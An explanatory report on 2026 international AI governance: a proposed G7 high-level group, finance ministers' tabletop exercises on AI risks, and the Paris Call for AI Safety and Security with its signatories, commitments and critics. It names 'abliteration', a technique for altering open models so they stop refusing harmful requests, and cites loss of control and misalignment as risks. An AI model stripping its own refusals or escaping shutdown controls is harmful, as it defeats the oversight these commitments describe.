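Suppose criminals used a stolen frontier model to attack payment systems in three G7 countries on the same night. Cybersecurity agencies would know how the attackers got in, and central banks would know which payments had failed. Digital ministries would probably have the best contacts at the company that made the model, while foreign ministries would have to deal with the country where the attackers were based. Each could talk separately to its counterparts abroad, but nobody would be responsible for combining the information. A small group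 of senior officials, each authorized to speak for their whole government, could do that.

The group would be less obviously useful if Washington again cut off its allies. None of the four channels specialises in export controls. A high-level group could let allies complain within hours, but it could prevent a cut-off only if the United States agreed to give notice. France is not reported to have proposed such a rule.

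France presented the group as one of several measures that members had considered. They did not decide to create it, and France did not say who would sit on it or when it might start.

### The finance ministers' exercises

The G7 finance ministers had already gone a little further in their own area. They met with central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

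In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis without touching any computer systems. An organiser might tell them that a new model has found a flaw in software used by forty banks, then that two of the banks have stopped making payments, and then that a newspaper has the story. At each step the participants say whom they would call and what they would order. They often discover that two authorities each expected the other to act, or that nobody has the right weekend telephone number.

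AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so a procedure that allows banks two weeks to install an update may no longer be fast enough. Officials can practise for this change.

The Cyber Expert Group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across the G7 countries on 18 May, so it has relevant experience. An exercise would go further than the leaders' request in June, summarised in MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026), but officials had not announced a date for one by mid-October.

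### The Paris Call of 9 November

In June Macron had also said that several leaders would meet, and on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, he brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories list "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the earlier efforts they build on, but it is not a G7 text.

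The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The six countries on the first list of signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

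That made four of the seven G7 countries. Germany and Italy were not on the list, although the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn had signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and Synthesia also signed. The Japanese developer Sakana AI appears on the first list of companies but not on the Dutch government's list.

The signatories made three main promises:

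- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They will also have ways to shut down any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use.
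- They will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open-weight models, such as Mistral's, running on customers' computers. The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They promised no specific remedy and said any response should preserve the benefits of open models.

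CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, such as a test result at which a developer must stop. The criticism is fair. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which lets most of them carry on as before. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little where those authorities have set none. The public repository is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether it exists and what it contains.

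The Paris Call is the closest text yet to Macron's platform. He had described a forum of democracies, but Bahrain is a monarchy whose king holds most of the power. He also let companies sign, a question he had left open in June. The table compares the three texts that came out of France's work on frontier models in 2026, excluding the leaders' statements.

| | May declaration | October chair's statement | Paris Call |
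|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | All G7 digital ministers | France | Nine governments, several companies and civil society groups |
| Risks from the models | Design flaws, security vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity problems, loss of control | Growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control |
| Action before release | No request for tests | Measures that developers could take | Independent evaluation where appropriate |
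| The United States | Agreed to the text | Took part in the meeting | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |

The United States was less committed to the texts that covered more. This seriously limits any rules on frontier models, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without the US government.

### The American presidency in 2027

In its latest known G7 work on AI, the French presidency hosted a competition summit on key inputs such as chips, computing power and data. The Autorité de la concurrence reported the summit in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 December. Competition authorities can act against a dominant supplier that shuts out a rival developer, but they have no power over a government that restricts exports.

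The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January. France can propose the high-level group again before the end of the year, but Washington would have to convene it, and no American plan for AI in the G7 is known yet.

American officials have some reason to want the group, because allies could help keep dangerous abilities from hostile users by tightening their own security and reporting attempted thefts. They also have a reason to avoid it, because allies could use the same meetings to challenge the next restriction. Judging by the events of 2026, the United States is more likely to accept cooperation on cyberattacks and stolen models than common rules for American developers.

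The United States has recent practice in chairing such talks because it held the G20 presidency in 2026. The Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the G20's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and secured a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) reports that the statement covers AI, research, intellectual property, worker training and supply chains. This suggests that an American G7 programme might also put innovation first.

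Governments that want international standards may therefore pursue them in other forums, such as the G20, which, unlike the G7, includes China. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants to put international AI standards on its agenda, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

The United States has also been talking to China directly. After a summit in September, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI,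 but neither side put this in a written statement after the talks. Washington announced the incident channel a month before France listed a high-level group of allies as an option.
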